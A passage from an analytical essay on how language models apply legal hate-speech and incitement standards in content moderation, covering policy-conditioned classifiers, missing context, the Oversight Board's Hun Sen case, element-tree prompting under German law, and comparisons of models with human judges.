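If a model's own idea of hate speech competes with the written definition, a developer can try to train the model to rely on the definition. Chakrabarti and colleagues took this approach with CoPE, which they fine-tuned from the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They wrote policies of varying strictness for seven areas, including hate speech and violent threats, and labelled the same posts under each policy. A post might violate a strict policy on hate speech but comply with a permissive one. Training includes both labels, so the model can predict both correctly only by using the policy text.

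On posts and policies held back from training, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Its F1 for harassment was lower, at 73%. The two lead authors work for Zentropi, which released the model. They produced most of the labels with a moderation tool based on GPT-4. The tool labelled each post under two wordings of the same policy, and people reviewed mainly the posts where the two labels differed. If the tool made the same mistake under both wordings, people were unlikely to notice, and CoPE would score higher for repeating it.

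*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that also takes its rules from the user's policy, but identifies each rule by a code that has no meaning outside that policy. These codes might weaken the influence of familiar labels, although the text of a rule can still contain a word like "incite". The 4-billion-parameter version of the classifier gave the right yes-or-no verdict 71.8% of the time on DynaBench, a test of user-defined policies.

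Unless the text of each policy gives a clear answer, conflicting policies can't teach a model to use that text, because the model can still succeed by guessing what people usually find offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore required policies that independent readers would apply with close agreement, with an F1 of at least 0.9. On the invented German posts, Ludwig and colleagues report an F1 of 0.95 for the experts and 0.76 for lay people using the guide. By that rough comparison, section 130(1) might qualify if prosecutors did the labelling, but not if lay people did. A post like the one about the hostel on Mill Road would be unsuitable either way, because the method needs one correct label for each policy and competent lawyers could disagree about the label.

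## Facts that the words of a post do not contain

Even a model that applied section 130(1) exactly couldn't decide the hostel post from its two sentences, because much depends on what the resident's grandfathers did. If a crowd burned down a lodging house for foreign workers in the 1950s, and everyone in the local group knows the story, the post looks like a call for arson. If the grandfathers were instead famous for marching to the town hall with a petition, it looks like a call for another petition.

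A moderation model often has neither story. Most systems for detecting hate speech or toxicity classify a single comment without the thread around it, or even the comment it answers, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). If the model must answer yes or no, its verdict still rests on some unchosen assumption about the missing facts. That assumption broadens the standard if it is suspicious and narrows it if it is innocent.

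### Intent

Courts infer intent from evidence such as the speaker's testimony, earlier statements, private messages and conduct afterwards. A moderation system normally has only the post and perhaps an account name. Unless the text suggests otherwise, a model has to assume that the words are the poster's own and that the poster means them.

The first assumption leads systems to misjudge people who repeat hateful words to reject them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that language models failed to distinguish using words from mentioning them, and therefore flagged counterspeech as hate speech. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Such prompts should work best when the text shows that somebody is quoting, but sometimes the text doesn't show the poster's role.

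Vargas Penagos (2024), in *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, tested ChatGPT on statements from ten cases at the European Court of Human Rights. One was *Jersild v. Denmark*, in which the European court held that Denmark had violated a journalist's freedom of expression by convicting him over an interview with members of a racist group. ChatGPT received three versions of the interview: a bare transcript, a transcript that explained who the speakers were, and a copy of the second that called the interviewer a "journalist" instead of the "applicant". GPT-4 removed all three versions under each of seven prompts. GPT-3.5 removed all three under five of the prompts and rejected the other two prompts as too long.

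One of two customised chatbots did better. It removed the bare transcript but kept both versions that identified the speakers, explaining that exposing extremists can contribute to public debate. It is unclear why it did better. It had two of the European court's guides and Facebook's rules, but the other chatbot had the same two guides and removed everything, and all seven ordinary prompts had included Facebook's hate speech policy. The successful chatbot may have recognised the case, since it mentioned the *Jersild* judgment in one answer. The test is small and the models are old, but it suggests that telling a model who is speaking may not be enough.

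Listing the Rabat factors in the prompt didn't reliably help either. With them, GPT-3.5 removed 91% of the statements the court had protected, the highest false positive rate in the test. GPT-4 removed slightly fewer statements with the factors (64%) than with Facebook's policy alone (70%). Under the factors, a judge considers the context and the speaker's standing, but the prompt contained little or nothing about either.

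A model can also miss hateful posts if it treats posters as sincere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a meme that puts the words "family trip in Mexico" on a distressing picture of an immigrant family and a border agent. Two older models, Qwen2 and Claude 3 Haiku, classified it as non-hateful. Qwen2 described the phrase as humorous or ironic but did not identify the joke as cruel. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns that models may also wrongly flag harmless irony during a conflict because they rely on general patterns.

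### Audience

A court can ask listeners what they understood, or hear from an expert on the language. Such evidence was crucial in the Rwandan cases because some of the language was coded. Announcers on RTLM called Tutsis *inyenzi*, which means "cockroaches" and had been a name for Tutsi guerrillas in the 1960s. They also urged listeners to "go to work". Georges Ruggiu, an RTLM announcer who pleaded guilty in 2000, admitted that *inyenzi* had come to mean people to be killed, and "go to work" had come to mean killing Tutsis and the government's Hutu opponents.

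A moderation system may have the name and size of an online group, but it rarely has a record of what the members have been hearing on the radio for months. The model therefore has to assume an ordinary reader, who would take "go to work" to mean going to a job. Current models may well give the right answer for Rwanda, since they can learn it from histories and the tribunal's judgments, but none of those had been written in April 1994. Banning the words wouldn't have solved the problem either, because people also used "go to work" in its ordinary sense, and *inyenzi* is also the everyday word for cockroach.

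Newer codes cause the same difficulty. In some French online groups, "Suédois" (Swedes) is a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini took a remark about "teachers and Swedes" as a comparison of prices, and adds that a human who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake. Disguised spellings are easier because a reader can see that there is something to decode, whereas "Swedes" and "go to work" already make sense. Wisniak cites research in which language models, given some context, decoded up to 98.5% of altered terms such as "le$bean".

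Codes are probably hardest to recognise in languages with little training data, such as Amharic or Haitian Creole. Wisniak explains that developers often train multilingual models on machine-translated text, and the original text available in these languages may come from narrow sources such as religious works and Wikipedia. A model trained on such text could learn a word's dictionary meaning without learning how people use it in an argument. Wisniak's report reviews existing research and doesn't measure how many calls to violence models miss as a result. In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) argue that more text would not be enough, because language models and the tools that prepare text for them are designed around English and suit some other languages badly.

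### The speaker's influence

A court can hear evidence about what office the speaker holds, how many people follow them, and whether listeners have acted on their earlier speeches. A platform has some of this information but may send the model only the post. The model then has to treat the same words alike whether they come from a head of government or a teenager with few followers.

How a post containing a slur is judged can depend on an unstated assumption about who wrote it. Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves with affection or pride. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), members of the groups targeted by three slurs said whether they would report a post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would report it if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, scores from Google's Perspective API, an older tool that rates comments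 for toxicity, were closer to the answers for authors outside the group, so the tool was in effect treating the authors as outsiders. The group members also disagreed widely (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.06 and 0.21), so knowing the author's identity would not have settled every case.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on the same 300 posts. None reliably matched the community's judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. This makes sense if the models mainly lacked facts about the author and the setting, which a definition can't supply. Neither study varied the speaker's influence, which usually matters more for incitement than group membership does.

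### Likelihood

To judge how likely speech was to cause violence, a court can hear evidence about whether the crowd was armed, whether similar speeches had led to violence, and, as in *Claiborne Hardware*, what happened afterwards. A moderation system usually has, at best, a count of views and shares. A model with only the text must assume a typical level of risk for words of that kind. It would overestimate the risk from a threat shouted in an empty street and underestimate the risk from a hint to people who have already thrown stones at a hostel.

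Large platforms also make it harder to say what should be forecast. *Legal Approaches to Hate Speech Within the Internet Ecosystem* (Barata, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who thinks speech reaching billions of people requires thinking in terms of "statistical probability of harm". Post adds that no existing legal framework can do this without drastically over-regulating speech. Suppose a platform could predict that one in 10,000 similar posts would lead to an attack, but not which one. That might justify showing all of them to fewer people, but it wouldn't establish that any particular post was likely to cause violence, which is what *Brandenburg* requires.

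### Imminence

Witnesses can tell a court how far a crowd stood from its target and how soon anyone could have acted. A post's time stamp shows when it was published, but people may read it days later or share it again during the next protest. The resident wrote that the hostel was full "tonight". Without the date and the local news, a model has to guess whether a crowd is standing on Mill Road. It may miss a call to people who are already there if it assumes that the street is quiet, or treat an old complaint as an emergency if it assumes unrest.

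### A prime minister's speech

Meta's Oversight Board had to consider all these questions in a case about Hun Sen, then the prime minister of Cambodia. In January 2023 he gave a speech of an hour and 41 minutes, streamed live on his Facebook page. Opponents had accused his party of stealing votes, and he told them to choose between the "legal system" and "a bat". He threatened to gather party supporters to beat them up, and mentioned sending gangsters to their homes. About 22 minutes later he said, "we don't incite people and encourage people to use force".

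In *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a video. Two human reviewers at Meta had found no violation, and the company's specialists had disagreed but left the video up as newsworthy. The targets were political opponents rather than a national, racial or religious group, so Article 20(2) did not strictly apply, but the Board used the Rabat factors as a guide to the risk of violence.

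| Rabat factor | In the video | From other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Hun Sen's reply to claims about the 2022 local elections | A national election was due in July 2023, and the government had closed almost all independent traditional media |
| Speaker | A prime minister addressing his opponents | He had held power since 1985 and controlled the army, police and courts |
| Intent | Threats, then a denial | He had repeatedly threatened opponents before |
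| Content and form | "Legal system" or "a bat" | The ruling party regularly used the courts against the opposition |
| Extent | A speech at a public ceremony | His page had about 14 million followers, and the video about 600,000 views |
| Likelihood | Warnings to people he named | Assailants had attacked more than 30 opposition activists between 2017 and 2022 |

Some of these facts changed what the words meant. Telling critics to use the legal system would be good advice in a country with independent courts. Meta held that threats of legal action did not by themselves break its rule on violence, but the Board thought they amounted to threats of violence in Cambodia, given who controlled the courts and what had happened to earlier targets.

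Meta knew Hun Sen's record but assessed the risk differently from the Board. It said it could not determine his intent, and it saw no imminent harm because the threat was non-specific and unconnected to an ongoing conflict. The Board replied that he had named at least one opponent. It found harm both likely and imminent, although the election was six months away. An American court applying *Brandenburg* would probably not consider that imminent.

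The Board also had far more time than a moderator has. It had help from country experts and linguists, and it published its decision more than five months after the speech. By then, Human Rights Watch had linked the speech to several attacks on opposition members, a link that nobody could have known about on the day.

### Supplying the missing facts

A platform could easily give the model more information by adding the date, the thread and the speaker's office to the prompt. Wisniak suggests letting models retrieve current information from news sources and databases. Such a search would probably have found much of Hun Sen's public record.

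Experiments with conversation threads give this reply some support. Vargas Penagos describes a study by Kumar and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 applied the rules of 95 Reddit communities. Adding context corrected 35% of its errors, but it helped much more with false positives, which improved by 40%, than with false negatives, which improved by only 6%. This may be because a thread can show that a rude remark was a joke between friends, but does not explain coded language that everyone in it already knows. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports similarly mixed results from earlier classifiers. Article titles or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points in some studies, while in others generic context made no difference or worsened the results.

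Newer models can also use context differently from people. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, on replies to news comments. Human raters who saw only the reply were 2.48 times as likely to call it toxic if it answered a toxic comment as if it answered a non-toxic one. This ratio rose to 3.36 for raters who also saw the earlier comment, whereas for every model the ratio fell when the earlier comment was included.

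Yue and Vance also found that the models mistook addressing someone for attacking them. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Since people say "you" more often deep in a thread, Haiku's labels made it look as if discussions grow more toxic as they continue, which was wrong. The error was larger when Haiku was also shown the earlier comment. Toxicity is much broader than incitement, but a similar bias could affect judgments of incitement, because people who urge others to act often address them directly.

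Even a model that used context well would have to forecast the likelihood of harm and infer the speaker's intent, and the facts don't settle either. More evidence can improve both judgments, but Meta and the Board drew different conclusions about imminence from much the same record, just as annotators with the same background knowledge can disagree about a tweet.

Gathering the evidence also reduces people's privacy. *Blurred Boundaries* (Van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues, 2025), a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in the Netherlands, examined extremist posts that conceal their meaning. It tested a codebook on posts from nine accounts on Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. Coders looked for signs such as irony, coded language, references to extremist groups, subtle prompts to act and a presumed intent to cause harm. The study concluded that a universal and reliable framework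 for identifying such posts does not currently seem feasible. The signs rarely worked on their own, and many required deep knowledge of the user's history, the ideology or the platform.

Van Ginkel and colleagues anonymised the posts and followed strict data protection safeguards. A platform that wanted a user's history would instead have to link posts to the people who wrote them. For the hostel post, it might search the resident's old posts, group memberships and perhaps private messages. Doing this for every post would mean keeping political profiles of millions of people, nearly all of whom have broken no law. A criminal court, by contrast, examines one defendant after a prosecutor has found grounds for a case, and it often limits evidence about past conduct because it can prejudice a jury.

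A platform could intrude less by gathering context only for posts that look doubtful. That would help with quotations and reclaimed slurs, whose wording looks suspicious, but coded incitement may look too harmless for the platform to check its context. Reports from people who understand the code can help if someone with local knowledge reads them. Three users reported Hun Sen's video a total of five times, and Meta's automated systems closed the reports without human review. Reviewers saw the video only after the users appealed.

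## Counting offensive speech as illegal, and splitting the offence into elements

Models call many plainly lawful insults illegal. Missing facts don't explain this, though they can explain why a model misjudges an ambiguous post. Von Cossel asked six models to judge posts under section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, and all six flagged far more posts as illegal than the annotators had. Splitting the offence into separate questions largely fixed this for three of the models, but one of the others then missed nearly every illegal post.

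### Asking the model directly

The models were Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b. The shortest prompt was an instruction to assess whether social media comments were punishable under section 130(1) and to answer "y" or "n". Von Cossel compared the models' answers with the labels for the 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. About 80 of these posts counted as illegal.

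Recall was between 0.89 and 1.00, so the models missed few illegal posts. Precision was only 0.28 to 0.37, meaning that 63 to 72 of every 100 posts a model flagged were lawful by the annotators' labels. The scores imply that o1 caught all the illegal posts but also flagged about 155 lawful ones, roughly a fifth of the lawful posts in the test.

Precision would probably be lower on a real platform, where illegal posts are rarer. If one post in 100 were illegal and o1 still flagged a fifth of the lawful ones, only about 5 in every 100 flags would be correct. That estimate is pessimistic, because the dataset contains unusually many insults and a model should make fewer mistakes on posts about holidays or football.

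A much longer prompt did not reliably help. It contained the statute, a definition of each element, an explanation of which elements had to occur together, and instructions to work through the elements in the style of a German legal opinion before giving a verdict. Precision rose for four models and fell for GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. Mistral Large's precision rose the most, from 0.35 to 0.49, but its recall fell from 0.89 to 0.69.

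### Scope drift

Von Cossel uses the term "scope drift" for cases where a model confuses what is morally offensive with what is illegal. This is a form of silent broadening, which von Cossel traces to training. Datasets for detecting hate speech mostly record whether a post is hateful or toxic, but the law permits most hateful posts.

Von Cossel cites a German dataset, from *DeTox* (Demus, Pitz and colleagues, 2022), as having roughly nine toxicity labels for every illegality label. Six students labelled 10,278 Twitter comments and, by majority vote, classed 1,115 as hate speech and 131 as relevant to criminal law, a ratio of 8.5 to 1. For toxicity, which Demus and colleagues measured separately, the ratio is nearer 7.6 to 1. None of the students had legal training, and the researchers warn readers to treat the legal labels carefully.

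Zufall and colleagues found an even wider gap in the dataset that von Cossel used, where fewer than 1% of the abusive or insulting tweets were punishable under the EU's minimum standard.

These figures show that hatefulness is a poor guide to illegality. Von Cossel did not examine the models' training data, so we can't tell from this study where they learned to rely on hatefulness. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, suggest that safety training may be partly responsible, because it can make models oversensitive to harmful language. Both explanations seem plausible, and both could be true.

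In the most striking example, the prompts asked only about section 130(1), but German law bans Holocaust denial in section 130(3). With either kind of prompt, most models still flagged denial posts, and they sometimes flagged posts that merely mentioned the Holocaust. A platform that removes a denial post under the wrong paragraph has probably still removed something illegal, although a prosecutor would need to charge the right offence. Flagging a mere mention is worse, because it could lead a platform to remove a museum's announcement of a memorial service.

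### Building a tree of elements

Von Cossel's remedy is Rulemapping, a method that German courts, law firms and public agencies have used for more than twenty years, originally without language models. A lawyer divides the overall question, such as whether a post violates section 130(1), into smaller and smaller questions until each can be answered separately. The questions form a tree with the overall question at its root.

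The lawyer then writes a short note for each leaf, drawing on court decisions and legal commentaries. The model receives the post, one leaf question and its note, and must answer yes or no. Ordinary software combines the answers by fixed logic, so the model never gives the final verdict. For the part of section 130(1) that covers hatred and calls for violence, the logic is:

- illegal = attack AND protected target AND fit to disturb the public peace
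- attack = stirring up hatred OR calling for violent or arbitrary measures
- protected target = listed group OR part of the population OR individual attacked for belonging to one of these

The long prompt described the same logic in words, but nothing forced the model to follow it, so it could find that a post targeted no protected group and still call it illegal. Under Rulemapping, that finding always produces "lawful". If a court later changes the meaning of one element, the lawyer can rewrite the note for that leaf without changing the rest of the tree.

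### The post about "German potatoes"

Von Cossel illustrates the method with a post from the dataset that calls Germans a "degenerate subhuman race of German potatoes" and says they deserve to be "wiped out and replaced". "Potato" is derogatory slang for ethnic Germans.

| Question | Answer | Von Cossel's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an attack? | Yes | The post calls for violence |
| Is there a protected target? | Yes | Germans are a national group, and at about 90% of residents they are also a part of the population |
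| Is the post fit to disturb the public peace? | No | As the majority, Germans do not face a realistic threat of exclusion |

The law requires all three, so one "no" makes the post lawful under section 130(1).

Another lawyer could dispute that "no". Von Cossel bases it on a legal commentary, but the wording of section 130(1) makes no exception for speech against a majority. A call to wipe people out could disturb the peace if some readers were ready to act on it, whatever share of the population the targets made up. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the one about the target, because counting Germans as a protected group has no effect if speech against them can never disturb the public peace.

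A judge could avoid this difficulty by considering who wrote the post, who read it and what was happening at the time. If the note for the leaf says that speech against a majority can't disturb the peace, the model will probably answer "no" regardless of these facts, and the lawyer who wrote the note will have turned part of a standard into a rule.

The test could not have revealed a mistake at this leaf, because the dataset's labels leave out the public peace element. Under those labels, a call for violence against a national group is illegal, so a model that followed von Cossel's reasoning about the "potatoes" post would be marked wrong.

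### From broadening to narrowing

The table gives precision and then recall for each model on the 868 posts.

| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt | Element tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
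| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

With the tree, 80–86% of the posts that Mistral Large, GPT-4o and o1 flagged as illegal were illegal, compared with 34–37% with the short prompt. The models still found more than four-fifths of the illegal posts.

More than half of DeepSeek's flags were still wrong. The tree guarantees that the verdict follows from the answers at the leaves, but those answers can be wrong. For example, a model can still classify a post as stirring up hatred simply because it is offensive.

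GPT-5 mini went from broadening the standard to narrowing it, finding only about 11 of the 80 illegal posts. Its accuracy was still 92%, but a model that flagged nothing would have scored 91%.

A model can miss most illegal posts without being terrible at any one question, because its mistakes accumulate. To flag a post as illegal, it must answer "yes" on the attack, the target and the public peace. If it recognises each of these 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will flag 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of illegal posts. At 52% each, it will flag only 14%, which matches GPT-5 mini's recall. But a single leaf that nearly always returned "no" would have the same effect, and von Cossel does not report errors for each leaf.

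Von Cossel acknowledges that one wrong "no" at a required leaf decides the whole case. A person who was unsure about the public peace might give more weight to an extremely violent threat, but the tree can't. It also can't represent real doubt. For the post about the hostel on Mill Road, it would usefully show that the uncertainty is about whether the resident is calling for violence, but the model would still have to choose yes or no. Von Cossel suggests that future versions could use probabilities instead.

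Von Cossel also proposes using a direct prompt to pick out suspicious posts, a tree to check them, and experts to review what remains. This would save experts a lot of work, but they would not see any illegal posts that the tree had rejected. With GPT-5 mini running the tree, that would be most of the illegal posts.

Splitting an offence into elements can also make a system less selective, as it did in an earlier experiment on the same dataset. Zufall and colleagues first trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to judge the whole offence at once. It missed most offences, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. When they trained separate models for the elements and combined their answers in a tree, precision fell to 0.41 and recall rose to 0.43. The model for incitement to hatred performed very badly, probably because it had only 14 positive training examples.

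### How far to trust the improvement

Most of von Cossel's evidence measures agreement with lay people on posts that they could agree about among themselves. A check against a lawyer's labels covered 102 posts, of which only nine were illegal. With the tree, GPT-4o found eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five lawful posts, whereas it wrongly flagged 22 with the long prompt. Mistral Large also found eight and wrongly flagged seven. GPT-5 mini flagged only one post, which was lawful. These results are consistent with the main test, but they rest on few cases.

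It is also unclear which part of the method helped, because the tree both split the elements into separate questions and used software to combine the answers. Von Cossel could have separated these effects by applying the tree's fixed logic to the element-by-element findings in the long-prompt answers. If that had worked nearly as well as the tree, the main problem would have been that the models' conclusions didn't follow from their own findings.

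Von Cossel works for a Max Planck Institute and for the Rulemapping Group, which develops the method, and the experiment used a commercial version of the software. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though von Cossel published the models' verdicts. A legal researcher spent about three hours building the tree and another four or five refining it on about 50 posts that were not in the test. The long prompt used the same legal material, but von Cossel describes no similar effort to refine its instructions. The researcher also developed the tree with GPT-4o, so a tree developed with GPT-5 mini might have suited that model better.

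The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones might do better with any of the prompts. But Gnadt and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, still flagged far too much when asked directly about a related group of offences.

### Defamation in six steps

Their study was an entry in GermEval 2026, a competition for systems that analyse German text. In one task, systems had to decide whether each tweet from a right-wing extremist network fell under sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code, which cover insult and defamation. About 13% of the labelled tweets did.

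The labels follow a six-step scheme that Zufall and two co-authors published in 2019. The first two steps are to decide whether a tweet targets a living person or a specific group, and whether it disparages them. The third is to decide whether it expresses an opinion or claims a fact. For opinions, the last three steps are to decide whether the tweet is an insult that breaks a taboo and serves only to defame, whether it contributes to a debate of public interest, and whether it is mainly abuse presented as criticism.

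The decision tree stops assessing factual claims at the third step, because a court would need evidence outside the tweet to decide whether they were true. That is a sensible limit on what a model can judge from text. But when Gnadt and colleagues turned the scheme into a prompt, they told the model to mark these tweets as "NOT criminally relevant" under sections 185 to 187. The tree therefore narrows the law before the model answers anything. For example, a tweet falsely accusing a named teacher of stealing from pupils would be marked as not criminally relevant, even though sections 186 and 187 deal with this kind of claim.

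Like von Cossel, Gnadt and colleagues compared a single prompt with a tree. They tested four open models, first with all six steps in one prompt, and then with a separate question for each step and software that derived the result from the answers. The tree changed two things at once, so this comparison, like von Cossel's, can't show whether the separate questions or the fixed logic made the difference. The table gives precision, then recall, for prompts that also included labelled examples similar to the tweet.

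| Model | Six steps in one prompt | Steps asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.445 / 0.740 | 0.451 / 0.506 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.253 / 0.800 | 0.324 / 0.663 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.263 / 0.711 | 0.338 / 0.426 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.182 / 0.872 | 0.190 / 0.843 |

The tree made every model more selective, raising precision and lowering recall. But the gains in precision were small, and more than half of even the best model's flags were still wrong. Most of these models are much smaller than von Cossel's, they had to answer without reasoning first, and the offences differ. These results therefore don't refute von Cossel's, but they suggest that a tree alone won't usually bring precision above 0.80.

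In one test, GPT-5.5 received only the names and numbers of the sections. It caught every criminal tweet, but it flagged about two-thirds of the dataset, with a precision of 0.192. With separate steps and examples, its precision rose to 0.415 and its recall fell to 0.747. Since Gnadt and colleagues added the steps and examples together, either could have caused the improvement in precision.

Fine-tuning a model on the labels produced the opposite error. The small Gemma 4 E4B then had a precision of 0.702 but missed 57% of the criminal tweets. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for criminal and other tweets, was 0.741. The larger Gemma had nearly the same macro-F1, 0.733, with a precision of 0.445 and a recall of 0.740. A platform that compared only macro-F1 could unknowingly switch from a model that applies the law too broadly to one that applies it too narrowly.

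*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that won the task, with a macro-F1 of 0.83 on the competition's own test. Gnadt and colleagues reached 0.74 on the same test with their fine-tuned model and 0.72 with their best prompt. The winning system takes a majority vote among nine fine-tuned models and does not use the six steps. Steigerwald and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat prompting for every model they tried.

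A good score of this kind shows that a system reproduces the annotators' verdicts, but the system may have learned habits of this particular network instead of the law. Gnadt and colleagues also tested a program that finds the training tweet with the most similar wording and copies its label. This program has no information about the law, yet its macro-F1 of 0.644 beat most of the results from the three weaker models. For the winning system, Steigerwald and colleagues made up for a shortage of criminal tweets by adding 555 written by GPT-5.4 to the 415 real ones. Some of what the system learned about defamation may therefore reflect how GPT-5.4 portrays it.

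Asking about each step separately did reveal uncertainty that a single verdict would have hidden. When Gnadt and colleagues did this with Gemma 4 26B without giving examples, the model replied 648 times, for about a fifth of the tweets, that it needed more information to say whom the tweet was about. Often this was reasonable, because a tweet that says only "they" may not identify anyone. The researchers left these replies out of the scores. When they added examples that all ended in "True" or "False", the model almost always gave a verdict. The examples contained no information about who "they" were, so many of these verdicts were presumably guesses.

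## How models apply standards compared with judges and lay people

Judges and juries also misapply the law, so a model's mistakes are more informative when compared with theirs. Several researchers have given models cases that people had already decided in experiments. When those people were judges, the models usually followed the written law more closely than the judges did. Legal scholars call this formalism, the practice of deciding a case from legal rules alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and politics, regardless of the reasons they publish.

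### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 U.S. federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one simple point of law. Each judge read one of four versions, in which an earlier ruling either supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and the defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic. How sympathetic the defendant seemed had no bearing on the legal point.

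Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant's character. With only about eight judges per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But Spamann and colleagues later gave the same kind of appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again reported no precedent effects (*Judges in the Lab*, 2021).

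In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the 2016 case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected its decisions but sympathy didn't, which was the opposite of the judges' result but matched that of law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, with little success.

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. They are clearly right about sympathy, because a defendant's likeability doesn't change what the law means. They are less clearly right about precedent. Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent in the case as weak, and judges may give a weak precedent little weight, so whether to follow it was closer to a borderline question than a clear one. The judges who departed from it did not necessarily get the law wrong, and GPT-4o may have treated it as more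 binding than it was.

### A car accident under a rule and under a standard

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The judges had to choose which state's law applied, which could determine whether damages were capped.

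Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where the test is a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where the test is a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The standard still had a fairly clear answer here, because it favoured the state where both parties lived.

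Posner and Saran gave this problem to newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models made errors. The judges reached the correct result 52% of the time.

Judges could score 52% on a question with two answers by guessing or by following a fixed habit. Judges who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right under Wyoming's rule and wrong under South Dakota's standard, so they would score about 50% overall. In a summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule. Judges who always avoided the cap would also score about 50%, and in an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) found that many judges awarded full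 compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

Both versions of this task lay in the standard's core, since the researchers could mark answers right or wrong. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it could apply a standard when the answer was determinable, which many federal judges failed to do. The score doesn't show how GPT-5 would handle a dispute in which two states had equally good claims.

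### Error or judgment

There is good evidence that many of the judges' departures from the law were mistakes. Judges departed from it even in Wyoming, where the rule gave them no factors to weigh. Those who used the old rule in South Dakota seem to have acted from habit, since the standard required them to consider more than the place of the accident. Klerman and Spamann also found no sign that sympathy for either party influenced the result, so the judges do not seem to have tailored their decisions to the parties.

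Sympathy can also lead judges to decide general questions badly. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes an experiment about a jail that strip-searched all new inmates. Judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional when the challenger was a student arrested at a protest than when he was a man arrested for a violent crime, even though they knew in both cases that their ruling would apply to every inmate.

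The more charitable reading is that judges were using discretion the law gave them. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they accept that a judge applying a standard may be exercising the discretion it grants. A weak precedent leaves similar discretion. If the law is doubtful, a judge may reasonably ask which reading would treat the defendant justly.

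Posner defended human judging in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He pointed out that law students, like the models, apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" There are other reasons not to appoint students, such as their inexperience with witnesses and evidence, so the comparison counts less against the models than it seems to. Posner's explanation of the models' behaviour is more persuasive. He thinks they learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influenced the judges. A model could then reproduce the formal style of an opinion without having learned how judges use their discretion.

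The first reading fits the car accident results better. The war-crimes results are harder to interpret, although it counts against the judges that none of them could openly write that they had departed from a precedent because the defendant was likeable.

Incitement cases offer a further reason to welcome a decision-maker who ignores sympathy, because a judge who likes antiwar students and despises the Ku Klux Klan might hear "later" as harmless talk from Gregory Hess but as a threat from a Klan leader.

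### Telling a model to follow the law or to do justice

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) studied cases in which a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just in the circumstances. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The study used six short fictional cases and collected about 50,000 decisions.

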